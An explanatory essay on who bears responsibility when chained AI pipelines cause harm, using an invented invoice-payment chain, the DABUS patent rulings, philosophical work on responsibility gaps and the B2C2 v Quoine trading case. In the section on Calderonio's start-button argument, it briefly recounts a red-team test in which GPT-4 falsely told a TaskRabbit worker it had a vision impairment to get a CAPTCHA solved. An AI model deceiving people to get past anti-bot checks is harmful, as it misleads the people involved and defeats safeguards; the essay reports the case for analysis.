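# Assigning responsibility in chained AI pipelines that appear fully autonomous

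## What a chained AI pipeline is and where people specify it

A chained AI pipeline is a series of automated components in which the output of one triggers or feeds the next. Companies use such chains to process invoices, screen job applicants, trade and write software. People choose what a chain is for, what data its parts learn from, what it may access or change, and when it must stop. Once it is running, though, it can go from the first input to the final action without anyone approving a step, and from outside it appears to act on its own. When a chain causes harm, courts, investigators and engineers have to trace the harm back to the choices people made. They then have to decide separately whether any of those people is responsible for it.

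### How a chain is built

In an invented example, a company manages an apartment building and pays the building's bills from a maintenance fund that belongs to the residents. It has replaced its accounts clerk with a pipeline of four components. An invoice reader turns each emailed PDF into fields such as contractor, date and amount. A fraud classifier trained on past invoices scores each new one between 0 and 1 for its resemblance to known frauds, and any invoice scoring 0.5 or above goes to a person. The rest go to a large language model, which receives the fields, the score, a list of approved contractors and written instructions (the prompt), and decides whether to pay, refuse or refer the case to a person. If it decides to pay, it calls a payment tool, which sends the money.

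Triggers and hand-offs join these parts. The arrival of an email triggers the invoice reader, and each output then triggers the next stage. The hand-off is what one stage passes to the next, and it can be much less than the earlier stage had. This invoice reader works from an image of the page and computes a confidence figure for every field, but it passes on only the fields. The language model therefore receives an amount with no indication of whether it was read from clear print or a smudge.

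The software developer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, lists five ways of linking calls to language models. The simplest is prompt chaining, a straight line in which each call processes the output of the one before. Cloudflare's *Agentic patterns* also describes this method. In routing, a first call picks the model or step that comes next. Builders can also run several calls side by side, have one "orchestrator" model assign work to others and merge the results, or have one model check another's work.

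A pipeline loops if, for example, a second language model reviews every decision to pay and can send it back with an objection. The loop ends when the reviewer agrees or, after three rounds without agreement, the case goes to a person. An orchestrator is an AI agent, meaning a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions with software tools. It can write the instructions that another model follows, and a human may never read them. But a person gave the orchestrator that power and decided what the other model could access.

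Real products come close to the example. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in its Business Central accounting software that picks up unread email from a mailbox, sends PDF attachments to a text-recognition service, identifies the vendor, drafts the invoice details and turns the draft into a purchase invoice. A human supervisor reviews the incoming email, helps when the agent cannot identify a vendor, checks any new vendor record and can correct the draft. Microsoft says it intends to make some of these human steps optional in time, depending on how the customer configures the product.

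### Why nobody seems to be acting

A plumber on the approved list emails an invoice for $1,840. The printed 1 has a long upper stroke, so the invoice reader outputs $7,840. The fraud classifier correctly gives a score of 0.1, because the invoice is honest. The language model returns a decision to pay, since the contractor is approved and the amount is plausible. The reviewing model receives the same fields and approves the decision in the first round. The payment tool checks the sum against its limit of $10,000 and sends it. The fund is short by $6,000, and the plumbing firm closes before anyone asks for the money back.

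No person did anything that morning, and no single component overpaid the plumber by $6,000 on its own. The invoice reader misread the amount but couldn't pay anyone, while the payment tool that sent the money had no access to the invoice. An engineer who inspected the parts one at a time would find a routine misreading in the first stage and nothing wrong with the later ones, which all handled their input correctly.

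Inattention adds to the effect. Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) point out in *Reframing AI Discourse* that people stop watching a device that needs no help from them, so they do not know what input it has received and cannot predict what it will do. Conversely, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026) reports in *The Limits of Artificial Agency* a pilot study with humanoid robots in which making the robot's workings visible improved people's understanding of it and made it seem less autonomous to them. This evidence is slight because the study was only a pilot, and a robot's workings are easier to make visible than those of a chain of software from several suppliers.

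Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* calls the product "autonomous" and says it operates independently, but also states that the agent creates only drafts and never posts an invoice without explicit human approval.

People choose how closely to supervise an agent, and their choices vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on Claude Code, a programming agent that by default asks its user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that many had changed how they supervised rather than stopped supervising.

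Anthropic also examined almost a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are uncertain because a Claude model made the classifications and because Anthropic, even as the model's supplier, could not link calls into longer sequences or see whether a customer's staff checked the results later.

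### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Johnson and Verdicchio blame much of the confusion on two meanings of the word "autonomy", which they distinguish using a small trading program. The program compares companies by fixed criteria and buys shares in the best one. If two companies tie, one version of the program prompts its user to choose. Another version selects one itself, perhaps by taking the first name alphabetically, the older company, or one at random.

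The second version is more autonomous. Autonomy takes more than the absence of a person, because a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers also runs without help. The programmer settled every step of that program in advance, whereas the trading program's course depends on data that arrive while it runs. Johnson and Verdicchio therefore call an artefact autonomous when its course of action takes shape at run time, without human intervention and according to conditions in its environment. This is operational autonomy. It comes in degrees, and the invoice chain has a good deal of it.

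In its other meaning, autonomy is a person's capacity to decide, choose and act freely. This capacity makes someone a moral being, who can keep a promise because it is a promise. Operational autonomy does not imply that a system has purposes of its own, though a resident who hears that an "autonomous" system spent the maintenance fund may imagine that it does. Even the random tie-break is in the program because a designer put it there, a point Bryson also makes in an essay for BBVA OpenMind.

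The confusion does practical damage after a failure. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue that people accept "autonomous behavior" as a complete explanation and stop asking who set the permissions, designed the training and authorised the launch. Johnson and Verdicchio call this habit of overlooking the people "sociotechnical blindness". To remedy it, they propose using "AI system" only for the artefact together with the people and institutions that make it useful.

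One part of their argument is now dated. In 2017, they held that a device's behaviour stays within its programming and hardware, citing a Microsoft chatbot that learned racial slurs from Twitter users but did not learn to use internet banking. Today, an AI agent with a web browser and a saved password can open a bank's website without anyone having written an instruction to do so. Its behaviour still has limits, but they now depend mostly on the permissions people grant, which can be very broad.

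### The human decisions behind the invoice chain

A human specification is any decision by a person that fixes what a system is for or how it may act. Developers, deployers and operators commonly make these decisions. A developer builds a component, a deployer puts the system to use, and an operator sets up and runs a particular instance. In the example, the management company is the deployer and its accounts administrator is the operator. A consultant joined the components and counts as another developer.

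| Decision | In the invoice chain | Who made it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Pay contractors within five days, without a clerk | Director of the management company |
| Training data | Which old invoices the classifier learned from, and which of them counted as fraud | Classifier's developer and its hired labellers |
| Threshold | A fraud score of 0.5 sends an invoice to a person | Administrator, on the developer's advice |
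| Prompt | Pay approved contractors promptly and refer anything unusual | Administrator |
| Trigger | Any email with a PDF starts a run | Administrator |
| Connection | Fields cross to the next stage, confidence figures do not | Consultant |
| Permission | The language model can pay without a second signature | Director |
| Spending limit | $10,000 for each payment | Payment tool's developer, as a default |
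| Stopping condition | The two models exchange at most three rounds | Consultant |
| Alerts | Warnings go to the building manager's mailbox | Administrator |
| Launch | The tests were good enough for the clerk to go | Director |

Some of these choices hardly felt like decisions to the people who made them. The $10,000 limit was the payment tool's default, and the administrator didn't change it. The labellers had probably never heard of the building. Medsker and Virmani stress how much supposedly automatic work depends on labellers and on the junior staff who correct a system's mistakes, and that most of this labour goes unseen.

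Microsoft's documents show a similar division for its product. The customer picks the mailbox, an administrator assigns the agent's permissions, and users can stop a task partway. Microsoft decided that the agent skips any email with more than ten attachments. It also lists anomaly detection as unsupported, so customers can't rely on the agent to notice a bill four times the usual size.

### Who accepted 81%?

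Suppose each of the four main stages handles 95% of its inputs correctly, and errors at different stages are independent. Then about 81% of runs (0.95⁴) would be correct at every stage, and about 1,855 of every 10,000 invoices would have at least one error. For 95% of runs to be correct at every stage, each stage would have to be correct about 98.7% of the time.

The 81% figure assumes that the stages err independently, which is a strong assumption, but the true figure can't be much lower. It could range from 80%, if no two stages ever erred on the same invoice, to 95%, if all four always erred on the same ones. Bad scans probably cause errors in several stages at once, which would raise the figure above 81%. Some errors are also harmless, such as a wrong date on a bill that was due anyway, and a later stage may catch others.

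Somebody must have accepted the 81% figure, but it is hard to say who. Each developer may have tested one component, found 95% and judged that good, but none of them promised anything about the whole chain. The consultant produced the 81% by connecting the components, perhaps without calculating it, and the director accepted it by launching the pipeline, perhaps without asking about it.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how even a single model's error rate can serve as an excuse. If a skin-cancer detector achieves its promised 94% accuracy, its developers can say they expected every misclassification. In a chain, each developer can truthfully say this about their own stage, while nobody is responsible for the combined error rate.

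An accuracy percentage also hides which errors people chose to accept. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 invoices are fraudulent. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier catches 90 frauds and delays 495 honest invoices, so it makes 505 errors and is right about 95% of the time. At 0.8, it catches 70 frauds and delays 99 honest invoices, so it makes 129 errors and is right almost 99% of the time, but it lets through 30 frauds instead of 10. Whoever sets this single number on a settings page is judging whether avoiding delays to 396 honest invoices justifies paying 20 more fraudulent ones with other people's money.

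### What "responsible" can mean

The residents want to know who is responsible for their $6,000, but "responsible" can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these meanings using a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame for it. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome and would not suffice without it. By this test, the misreading was a cause, and so was the $10,000 limit, because a limit of $5,000 would have stopped the payment. But a human specification in the middle of a chain can also have nothing to do with a given harm. The three-round stopping condition wasn't a cause, because the reviewing model agreed in the first round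 and the condition never came into play.

Moral responsibility, or deserving blame or credit, requires more. The person must have been a cause of the outcome, had a practical chance to act otherwise, and been able to foresee the consequences. Blame also requires that the person fell short of a duty or of ordinary care. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot meet these conditions because they cannot choose to act otherwise. They conclude that an inquiry into blame cannot stop at the component that failed.

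The labellers did not know how their work would be used. The consultant has a weaker excuse, because anyone who connects an invoice reader to a payment tool can foresee that the reader might misread an amount. If nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

Accountability is a duty to explain and justify what happened to someone who can impose consequences. Cooper and colleagues take this idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defined it as a relation between an actor and a "forum" with the standing to question and to sanction. Bryson looks at it from the side of society, as its capacity to trace responsibility. The duty does not wait for a finding of fault. The director owes the residents an explanation even if every choice in the table was sensible. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something else, namely deserved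 blame.)

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to face a penalty. In the tort of negligence, a claimant in a common-law country has to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a harm of the kind the duty covers. Liability can also arise without personal fault, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong or a producer for a defective product. The management company might have to repay the residents under its contract although no one at the company deserves blame.

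For Porter and colleagues, causal responsibility is necessary for blame and for liability, but not sufficient for either. Finding the person who set the limit is therefore only the first step in assigning them.

### Many hands

People at several firms made the eleven decisions in the table, and most of them never met. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. This is called the many hands problem, and it is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described how so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government policy that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Thompson rejected two common solutions, which were to hold the person at the top responsible or to spread responsibility over the whole group. He preferred to ask what each person caused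 and willed.

*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) shows that this question can be taken much further than people assume, partly by describing the outcome narrowly. Nobody at the management company "lost the residents' money", but someone left the confidence figures out of the hand-off. Failing to foresee a particular mistake also doesn't excuse an executive if mistakes of that type are common enough that any competent person would guard against them.

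Thompson concedes that the method has limits, because the harm from a large disaster can exceed the total that investigators can fairly attribute to individuals. For the remainder, Thompson proposes naming overseers in advance to monitor the structure and change it, so that everyone knows whom to ask next time. The invoice chain has no overseer, only a mailbox for alerts, and the payment didn't trigger an alert.

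As a warning, Thompson cites the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which deliberately assigned no individual blame. Its report described management failures but did not identify who had failed to share or pool information, so reformers could not use it to learn which offices to redesign. Engineers leave out the same kind of information when they write up a failed chain as "the pipeline misrouted the payment."

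Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, restate the four levels at which it operates. Within a company, no one person makes all the development decisions. Separate groups write separate modules, often on top of code from outside. Finished programs depend on other programs, and hardware failures can be hard to distinguish from faults in the code.

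Machine learning adds a further layer, because a component may contain a model that another company trained, and many people may have helped choose its data, design it and test it. This is true of both the fraud classifier and the language model. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless regard tracing a harm through these layers as a solvable technical problem, not an absolute limit on what anyone can know. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what a chain's builders chose to record.

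Four questions apply to any real chain. What were the links, and what passed between them? What made the whole chain look autonomous? Which human decisions did it depend on? What did courts, investigators or researchers conclude about those decisions? The first three can be answered for the plumber's invoice.

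## Does human design settle who is responsible?

Eleven human decisions lay behind the plumber's payment. Joanna Bryson holds that decisions like these lie behind everything an AI system does, so society can always hold people to account for it. The American inventor Stephen Thaler disputes that humans are always involved, and he told patent offices around the world that his machine DABUS worked without any human contribution. Philosophers have argued since 2004 that people can't always be held to account, because there may be nobody to blame even when every human decision is known.

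### Bryson's argument from design

Bryson (2020), in *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the word "artificial", which means that people made the thing it describes. With two points added from Bryson's other writing, on hand-built parts and on chance, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI exists only by design. People produce it intentionally and for a purpose.
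2. Machine learning is no exception, because people build part of every learning system by hand.
3. If a system behaves randomly, a designer chose to put the randomness in.
4. People can document the decisions they make when they design, train, test and run a system.
5. Society can therefore always hold to account whoever produced it.

Bryson calls it a tautology that AI comes from design. Nothing counts as an artefact unless people made it, so no discovery about a system's behaviour could refute the claim. But the claim does not show which decisions mattered to a particular harm.

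Bryson argues that people design machine learning systems too, even though a learning algorithm finds regularities in data that no programmer wrote down. Before any learning can start, someone has to connect a source of data to a structure that can store what the algorithm finds. People also choose the algorithm, the training data, how good the system must be before release, and the tests that check whether it is good enough. If the system goes on learning in use, they choose whether to go on testing it. The classifier's developer chose the old invoices that led to the plumber's invoice getting a fraud score of 0.1, even though nobody wrote a rule assigning that score.

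Dignum (2017) takes the opposite view to Bryson on randomness, concluding in *Responsible Autonomy* that neither accountability nor responsibility is possible when a machine faces a moral dilemma and picks at random. If the consultant who built the invoice chain had added a random check that sends one invoice in 50 to a person, and the check missed the plumber's invoice, nobody would have chosen that result. But the consultant would have chosen to leave 98% of invoices unchecked. About 1,855 of every 10,000 invoices contain an error, and the check would find about 37 of them. Dignum is right about the single draw, but the consultant is still responsible for the odds, as Bryson argues. Bryson adds that courts already use such probabilities when they deal with medical outcomes.

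A common objection to the claim about documentation is that trained models are too complex for anyone to explain. Bryson replies that a company's auditors look for records or witnesses showing that people followed proper procedures, without ever explaining the employees' brain cells. An investigator can also treat a finished system as a black box, changing the inputs to see which changes alter the output. Investigators can therefore find out who released the invoice reader, and which tests they relied on, without knowing why its neural network misread a 1 as a 7.

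Bryson says only that builders can keep such records, and acknowledges that they often don't. The proposed remedy is for courts or legislators to treat a lack of care about accountability as negligence, and needless obscurity as deliberate evasion. Chains make the problem worse, because every developer may have perfect records of one component while nobody has recorded why the confidence figures aren't passed on at the first hand-off.

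Even with perfect records, Bryson's conclusion is about accountability, the duty to explain and justify. In Bryson's view, responsibility "is not a fact of nature", and no finding in biology or computer science marks a point where human responsibility has to end. Societies decide who is responsible, and Bryson wants them to keep responsibility with people, which is also why Bryson opposes making AI systems legal persons. Bryson doesn't derive blame from design, so anyone who argues that designers are to blame simply because they designed the system needs additional premises.

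### DABUS, a machine said to invent alone

Moral responsibility includes both the credit that patent law assigns and the blame that the residents of the apartment building want to assign. Thaler's case is a good test of whether there is always a human contribution to find, because inventors normally claim one and Thaler denied it. From 2018 he applied for patents on a food container with a fractal wall profile and a light beacon for attracting attention in an emergency, naming DABUS as the inventor. He said in an interview for Managing IP's *DABUS patent team discusses strategy and hopes* that naming himself would be "criminal" because the system had developed the invention without any human input.

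Thaler's company, Imagination Engines, describes DABUS as a swarm of separate neural networks, each containing related memories, perhaps of words, images or sounds. "Carefully controlled chaos" within and between the networks makes them connect and disconnect. Some form a chain that represents a compound idea, and this chain can trigger another that represents the idea's likely consequences. If the consequences include one of the networks the company calls "hot buttons", the system releases a simulated reward that strengthens the whole chain, while chains with undesirable consequences weaken. Strengthened chains become long-term memories, and a person can eventually question the system about its inventions.

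The company illustrates this with a toothbrush. DABUS would link hog whiskers, the idea of embedding, and a bamboo stalk. A chain of consequences would follow, from scraping teeth to removing food, limiting bacteria and avoiding decay. DABUS is therefore itself a chained pipeline of neural networks, in which one network's output brings in the next.

People specified much of Thaler's system. The patent blog Patentology (2023) recounts, with some scepticism, that Thaler got the idea of introducing noise between networks while watching videos of brain scans. The blog also questions why his patented design has cameras watch video screens when computers could pass the same numbers to each other directly. Imagination Engines says electronic exchange becomes too slow as the swarm grows. Whatever the reason, a person chose this design. Thaler also "equipped" his artificial inventors with the learning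 rules that bind memories together, according to Imagination Engines' *Stephen L. Thaler, Ph.D*. Presumably someone also filled the networks with memories and decided which consequences would count as hot buttons.

None of this refutes Thaler's claim that he did not think of the container, since he could have built every part of DABUS and still been surprised by its output. But the same facts do count against the phrase "without any human input", if it covers building the machine as well as conceiving the product.

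### What the patent courts decided

The judges who came closest to Bryson's position were German. In the Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* (2024), Thaler offered four ways of dealing with the inventor's name:

- DABUS, care of Stephen Thaler.
- No inventor at all.
- Thaler, with a sentence in the patent description saying that an AI called DABUS had created the invention.
- Thaler, with a note that he had prompted DABUS to generate it.

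The court accepted only the last, because it clearly presented DABUS as a means that Thaler had used.

The judges held that an inventor has to be a natural person, and that an applicant can reasonably be expected to name one even when an AI system made the main contribution. They wrote that, as science stands, no system searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. A human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it isn't inventive on its own. Contributions that had no influence on the success don't count, and neither do those made on another person's instructions. If the same rule applied to the fraud classifier, its hired labellers would get no credit.

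The German ruling is weaker support for Bryson than it first appears. The judges supported their statement about science by citing academic writing on AI and patents, not an inspection of DABUS. "Any preparation or influence" is also a very low standard, which anyone who builds a machine will meet. Above all, the judges were sure that a person could be found but left open which contribution makes someone the inventor. It might be enough to have made or owned the system, or it might take something closer to the result, such as special programming or training, starting the search, or selecting from several proposals. In a chain with several suppliers, a different person could have done each of these things.

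The Swiss Federal Administrative Court was more specific in June 2025. It held that a person must contribute to the AI process and recognise that there is an invention to qualify as an inventor. It then allowed Thaler's request to be named as the inventor himself. The test requires knowledge as well as contribution, much as the conditions for blame do.

British and American judges never had to look for a human contribution. The UK Supreme Court's *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023) concerned applications in which Thaler's lawyer had stated that the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS". British law defines an inventor as the "actual deviser" of an invention. The court held that this must be a natural person, and that owning the machine gave Thaler no right to a patent. The patent office could not question his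 factual claims, so the judges assumed they were true. In a passage reproduced by the law firm Keystone Law, the court said the question of whether DABUS really created the inventions "has therefore never been investigated". It added that if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor using "a highly sophisticated tool", the outcome might well have been different.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a human being, because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The US patent office had not challenged Thaler's account of the facts either, although it was inconsistent with his company's. In the US filing, DABUS is a "Creativity Machine", but on the company's website it is "an altogether different proposition" from Creativity Machines. The judges expressly did not rule on inventions that people make with the help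 of AI.

Two days after losing in the UK Supreme Court, Thaler named himself as the inventor in a related application, while still stating that DABUS had conceived the invention. *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025), a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, reports that the High Court in London rejected this in September 2025. His statement that he was the inventor was "obviously defective" because, by his own account, he had only trained the AI. In Germany he had succeeded by saying that he prompted the system. The outcomes differed partly because of the procedure and partly because of what he had written on the forms, not because any court had learned something new about the machine.

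The High Court had some sympathy for Thaler as a victim of his own honesty. As IPKat explains, other applicants are certainly naming people as inventors of things that AI created, and nobody examines their claims. Patent applicants gain by claiming a human contribution, while developers gain by denying it after an accident. An investigator should therefore be just as wary of a developer who says the system acted alone.

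### Matthias and the responsibility gap

Thaler denies that a human contributed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a different difficulty in 2004, which remains even if Bryson is right about design. Matthias described a responsibility gap as a situation in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them (quoted in Calderonio, 2025, *The Start Button Problem*).

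The argument from lack of control starts from the premise that it is unfair to blame people for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. What a learning machine does depends on what it has learned, and sometimes neither its makers nor its users can foresee or prevent a particular action. If such an action causes harm, they don't deserve blame for it. The machine can't deserve blame either, so nobody does. This argument applies even if people designed the machine and documented every decision they made.

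Robert Sparrow made a similar case about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), comparing the programmers of an autonomous system to the parents of grown children. Parents create and shape their children, but nobody punishes them for what their children do after leaving home. Other philosophers think the responsibility gap can be closed, and some deny that it exists.

Calderonio, a legal researcher, tries to narrow the question by asking whether a machine would do anything if nobody pressed the start button. The background is a test that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. The testers used a prompt to nudge it towards getting help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the testers prompted it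 to reason about its answer, and GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. People had supplied the goal, the tools and two hints, but they had not written the false claim.

### The factory that alters its own product

To isolate the problem, Calderonio imagines a fully automated car factory. A human operator presses a button to start each production cycle, and the machines run until they either build a car or fail.

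In one scenario, the robots assemble, paint and test a car that matches the blueprint. Calderonio thinks it reasonable to hold the operator responsible for this car, since there would be no car if nobody had pressed the button.

In the other, the robots find that a part is missing. They change the design, make a substitute out of other parts and finish a car that works but differs significantly from the blueprint. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the operator entirely responsible for this outcome, which the operator could neither foresee nor control. But the robots adapted because they ran a program that made them adaptable from the beginning, not because they decided to.

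Calderonio then considers the objection that humans respond to triggers too, and replies that someone whose alarm goes off can choose to stay in bed, whereas the factory has to start when its button is pressed. A programmer could add a rule that makes the factory randomly not start, but the factory would then be carrying out the programmer's decision, which is close to Bryson's point about chance. Calderonio also rejects Sparrow's comparison with children, because children gradually stop depending on their parents, while an AI system, however capable, still needs someone to activate it and give it an input.

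Calderonio applies this to Sparrow's own example, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander could have left it switched off, and could foresee that an autonomous weapon might make errors. Calderonio therefore thinks the commander can deserve moral blame, and describes pressing the button as the last relevant act of human will behind the harm.

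This works badly for chains. In the invoice example, the plumber pressed the start button, because any email with a PDF attached starts a run. Sending the invoice was the last human act before the payment, and without it the fund would have lost nothing, but the plumber had only sent an honest bill. Calderonio could reply that the real start button was the director's decision to launch the pipeline. That is more plausible, but only because the director knew what the pipeline was for and could have kept a clerk to check the payments. The director's responsibility then rests on knowledge and control, and having pressed the button adds nothing to it.

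The same is true in the factory example if the makeshift part cracks on the road and injures the driver. The operator is causally responsible because there would have been no car without the button press, and so is the engineer, who let the robots redesign a car instead of halting the line. But if the operator knew nothing about this feature and could only choose whether to start the shift, only the engineer looks blameworthy. The engineer knew that the robots would improvise, could have made them stop for a missing part, and should have asked whether an improvised part might be unsafe. If the engineer had warned the factory's owner to inspect every altered car and the owner had refused, the blame would shift toward the owner, even though the robots' program and the button would be the same.

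A specification can therefore prove causal responsibility, but it can't prove the knowledge, control or breach of duty that blame requires. Knowledge can also matter in court, as in a Singapore dispute over trading programs where the test became what the programmer knew.

### Blame for releasing what one cannot predict

Someone who can't predict a particular error may still know roughly how often errors will occur. The consultant could not have known that the invoice reader would read the plumber's 1 as a 7, but a reader that is right 95% of the time will misread about 500 of every 10,000 invoices.

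Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, insist that developers must carefully anticipate the problems of a learning system before they release it, and must reduce its risks. If they fail to, they bear fairly direct moral accountability for the resulting harm, even if they didn't foresee the particular event and couldn't control the system when it happened.

I think that answers a large part of Matthias's argument.

 

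This reasoning does not cover types of error that careful tests gave no sign of and that a reasonable developer would not have looked for. It also cannot mean that releasing anything unpredictable is negligent. Car makers know that some of their cars will crash, but nobody blames them for every crash. Calderonio's treatment of the commander misses this point. Whether a commander who knows that a weapon will sometimes make mistakes deserves blame depends on how often it makes them, how bad they are, and whether a safer way of doing the job was available.

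### Goetze's moral entanglement

In 2022, the philosopher Trystan Goetze proposed "vicarious responsibility" for harms that remain after everyone took reasonable care. Grodzinsky and colleagues explain the idea through his comparisons with parents and their children, and citizens and their country. People can feel shame for what their child or country has done, and accept that they should answer for it, without being directly to blame. Goetze calls this tie "moral entanglement" and thinks developers have a similar one to their software.

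On this view, the invoice reader's developer could owe the residents an explanation, and perhaps some help, without having done anything wrong. That is useful to people who have suffered a loss, because someone may still have to answer for the harm even if an inquiry finds no fault. But it doesn't close Matthias's gap, which concerns blame, because it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame for the harm.

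Vicarious responsibility can also understate a person's guilt. Grodzinsky and colleagues imagine a developer who writes software for hijacking heart pacemakers, which someone else then builds into a program for assassinating people. This developer bears direct moral guilt for the deaths, and regret would not be enough. But someone who contributes to an open-source machine-learning project that a stranger later misuses may be responsible only vicariously, depending on the details of the software and its use.

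### How far back responsibility reaches

Several parties handle most components before they cause any harm, so it matters how far up the chain an inquiry should go. In 2019, Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky proposed a method for deciding this, which they now call the Software Responsibility Attribution System. Its fixed-history model limits a developer's responsibility for what others later do with the software, while its chained-history model traces at least some responsibility back to the developer.

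Their example of a fixed history is a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. If the compiler works reasonably well, its developer has little responsibility for the programs people create with it. Their example of a chained history is software that estimates whether a tiny DNA sample matches a known person. The software's developer shares responsibility for later uses because the data are sensitive and the purpose is narrow.

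Five features determine which model fits. The table shows how Grodzinsky and colleagues judge AI in general, and then how the features apply to the invoice reader, assuming its developer sells it online to any business and changes it only by releasing new versions.

| Feature | AI in general | The invoice reader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to the hardware | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| Risk | Chained, because AI changes as it takes in new information | Chained, but for another reason: it doesn't change in use, but customers may pay out money on its readings |
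| Sensitivity of the data | Chained, because the developer chooses and cleans the training data | Chained, because invoices contain names, addresses and bank details |
| Control over future users, or knowledge of them | Chained, because the developer has little control over who acquires the AI | Chained, because any business can buy it |
| General or special purpose | Fixed, because the AI is general-purpose | Chained, because it only reads invoices |

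Four of the five features favour the chained-history model, so the reader's developer bears some responsibility for the lost $6,000. The system can't determine how much, because it has no weights for the features and no scale of responsibility, and its creators admit that a choice between two models may be too simple for some cases. It also doesn't establish that the developer did anything wrong. This developer supplied a confidence figure with every field, and the consultant left those figures out of the hand-off. If the developer had also published an honest error rate, most of the blame would probably belong further down the chain. If the reader was built on a general text-recognition library, the library's developers would have a good case that the fixed-history model applies to them.

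Grodzinsky and colleagues' position on control is compatible with Matthias's, though the two seem to conflict, because they concern control over different things. For Matthias, a lack of control over what a machine does once it is running removes responsibility. For Grodzinsky and colleagues, a lack of control over who gets the software increases the responsibility of developers who release it for anyone to use. A developer can still control who gets the software before release, through the price or the terms of a contract.

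Some open-source developers reject this reasoning. Grodzinsky and colleagues discuss interviews that Widder and co-authors conducted with people working on deepfake software, which produces fake but realistic images of people. Some interviewees said that the licence prevented them from controlling later uses, that somebody else would build the same thing if they didn't, or that software is only a tool. The licence argument is weak because the project's members chose the licence. If somebody else would have built the software anyway, one contributor may have made no difference, but that doesn't show that the contribution was careful or harmless.

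OpenAI was the downstream company in such a chain in 2023, when a bug in an open-source library let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the bug to the library and wrote that the company felt "awful". Grodzinsky and colleagues interpret this as expressing regret without accepting responsibility. The library's developers had caused the bug, but OpenAI had chosen to use the library in ChatGPT and held the conversations that users expected it to keep private.

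## Automated trades at 250 times the market price: B2C2 v Quoine

Late on 19 April 2017, a program owned by the trading firm B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. The program received 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Nobody at B2C2 or Quoine, and none of the buyers, knew of the trades until afterwards. Quoine cancelled them the next day, and B2C2 sued. The judges had to decide whose knowledge matters when two computer programs make a contract.

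### How the order book emptied

Quoine's exchange matched its customers' buy and sell orders in an electronic order book. Quoine also traded there as a market maker, constantly offering both to buy and to sell so that other people could find a deal. Its Quoter Program placed Quoine's orders using prices it collected from four other exchanges. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Lozada, estimated that the company made about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange.

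The sequence of events comes from two judgments, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) and, on appeal, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020):

1. On 13 April, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program could no longer fetch outside prices, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Its error notifications were switched off, and nobody noticed.
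2. Over the next six days, trading used up the orders already in the book.
3. At 11.31 pm on 19 April, the exchange's software calculated that a customer called Pulsar, which had borrowed ether from Quoine, might not be able to repay it. The software automatically placed orders to buy ether for Pulsar at the best price available.
4. Those orders took the cheapest offers first, at around 0.04 bitcoin, and then offers from other traders at between 0.05 and 1 bitcoin.
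5. At 11.52 pm, B2C2's program offered ether at 10 and 9.99999 bitcoin. There were no cheaper offers left, so the exchange matched these with Pulsar's orders. A minute later, it began closing the position of a second borrower, Yu Tomita, who also ended up buying from B2C2.

The price of ether had not jumped on other exchanges. Pulsar looked insolvent because the software measured its position against the orders then in the book. It multiplied the quantity a customer had borrowed by the difference between the opening price and the price at which the customer could buy the currency back from those orders. Someone who had borrowed 100 ether at 0.04 bitcoin each, and could only buy them back at an average of 0.5, would appear to have lost 46 bitcoin. The empty order book therefore triggered the forced purchases and left only absurd prices at which to make them.

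B2C2 received bitcoin worth about $3.7 million for ether worth about $15,000, at the rates its software used internally of $1,200 per bitcoin and $50 per ether. The exchange took more than 3,000 bitcoin from Pulsar's account, which contained 13.5. At the usual rate, 13.5 bitcoin would have bought about 338 ether, more than B2C2 sold to both customers combined.

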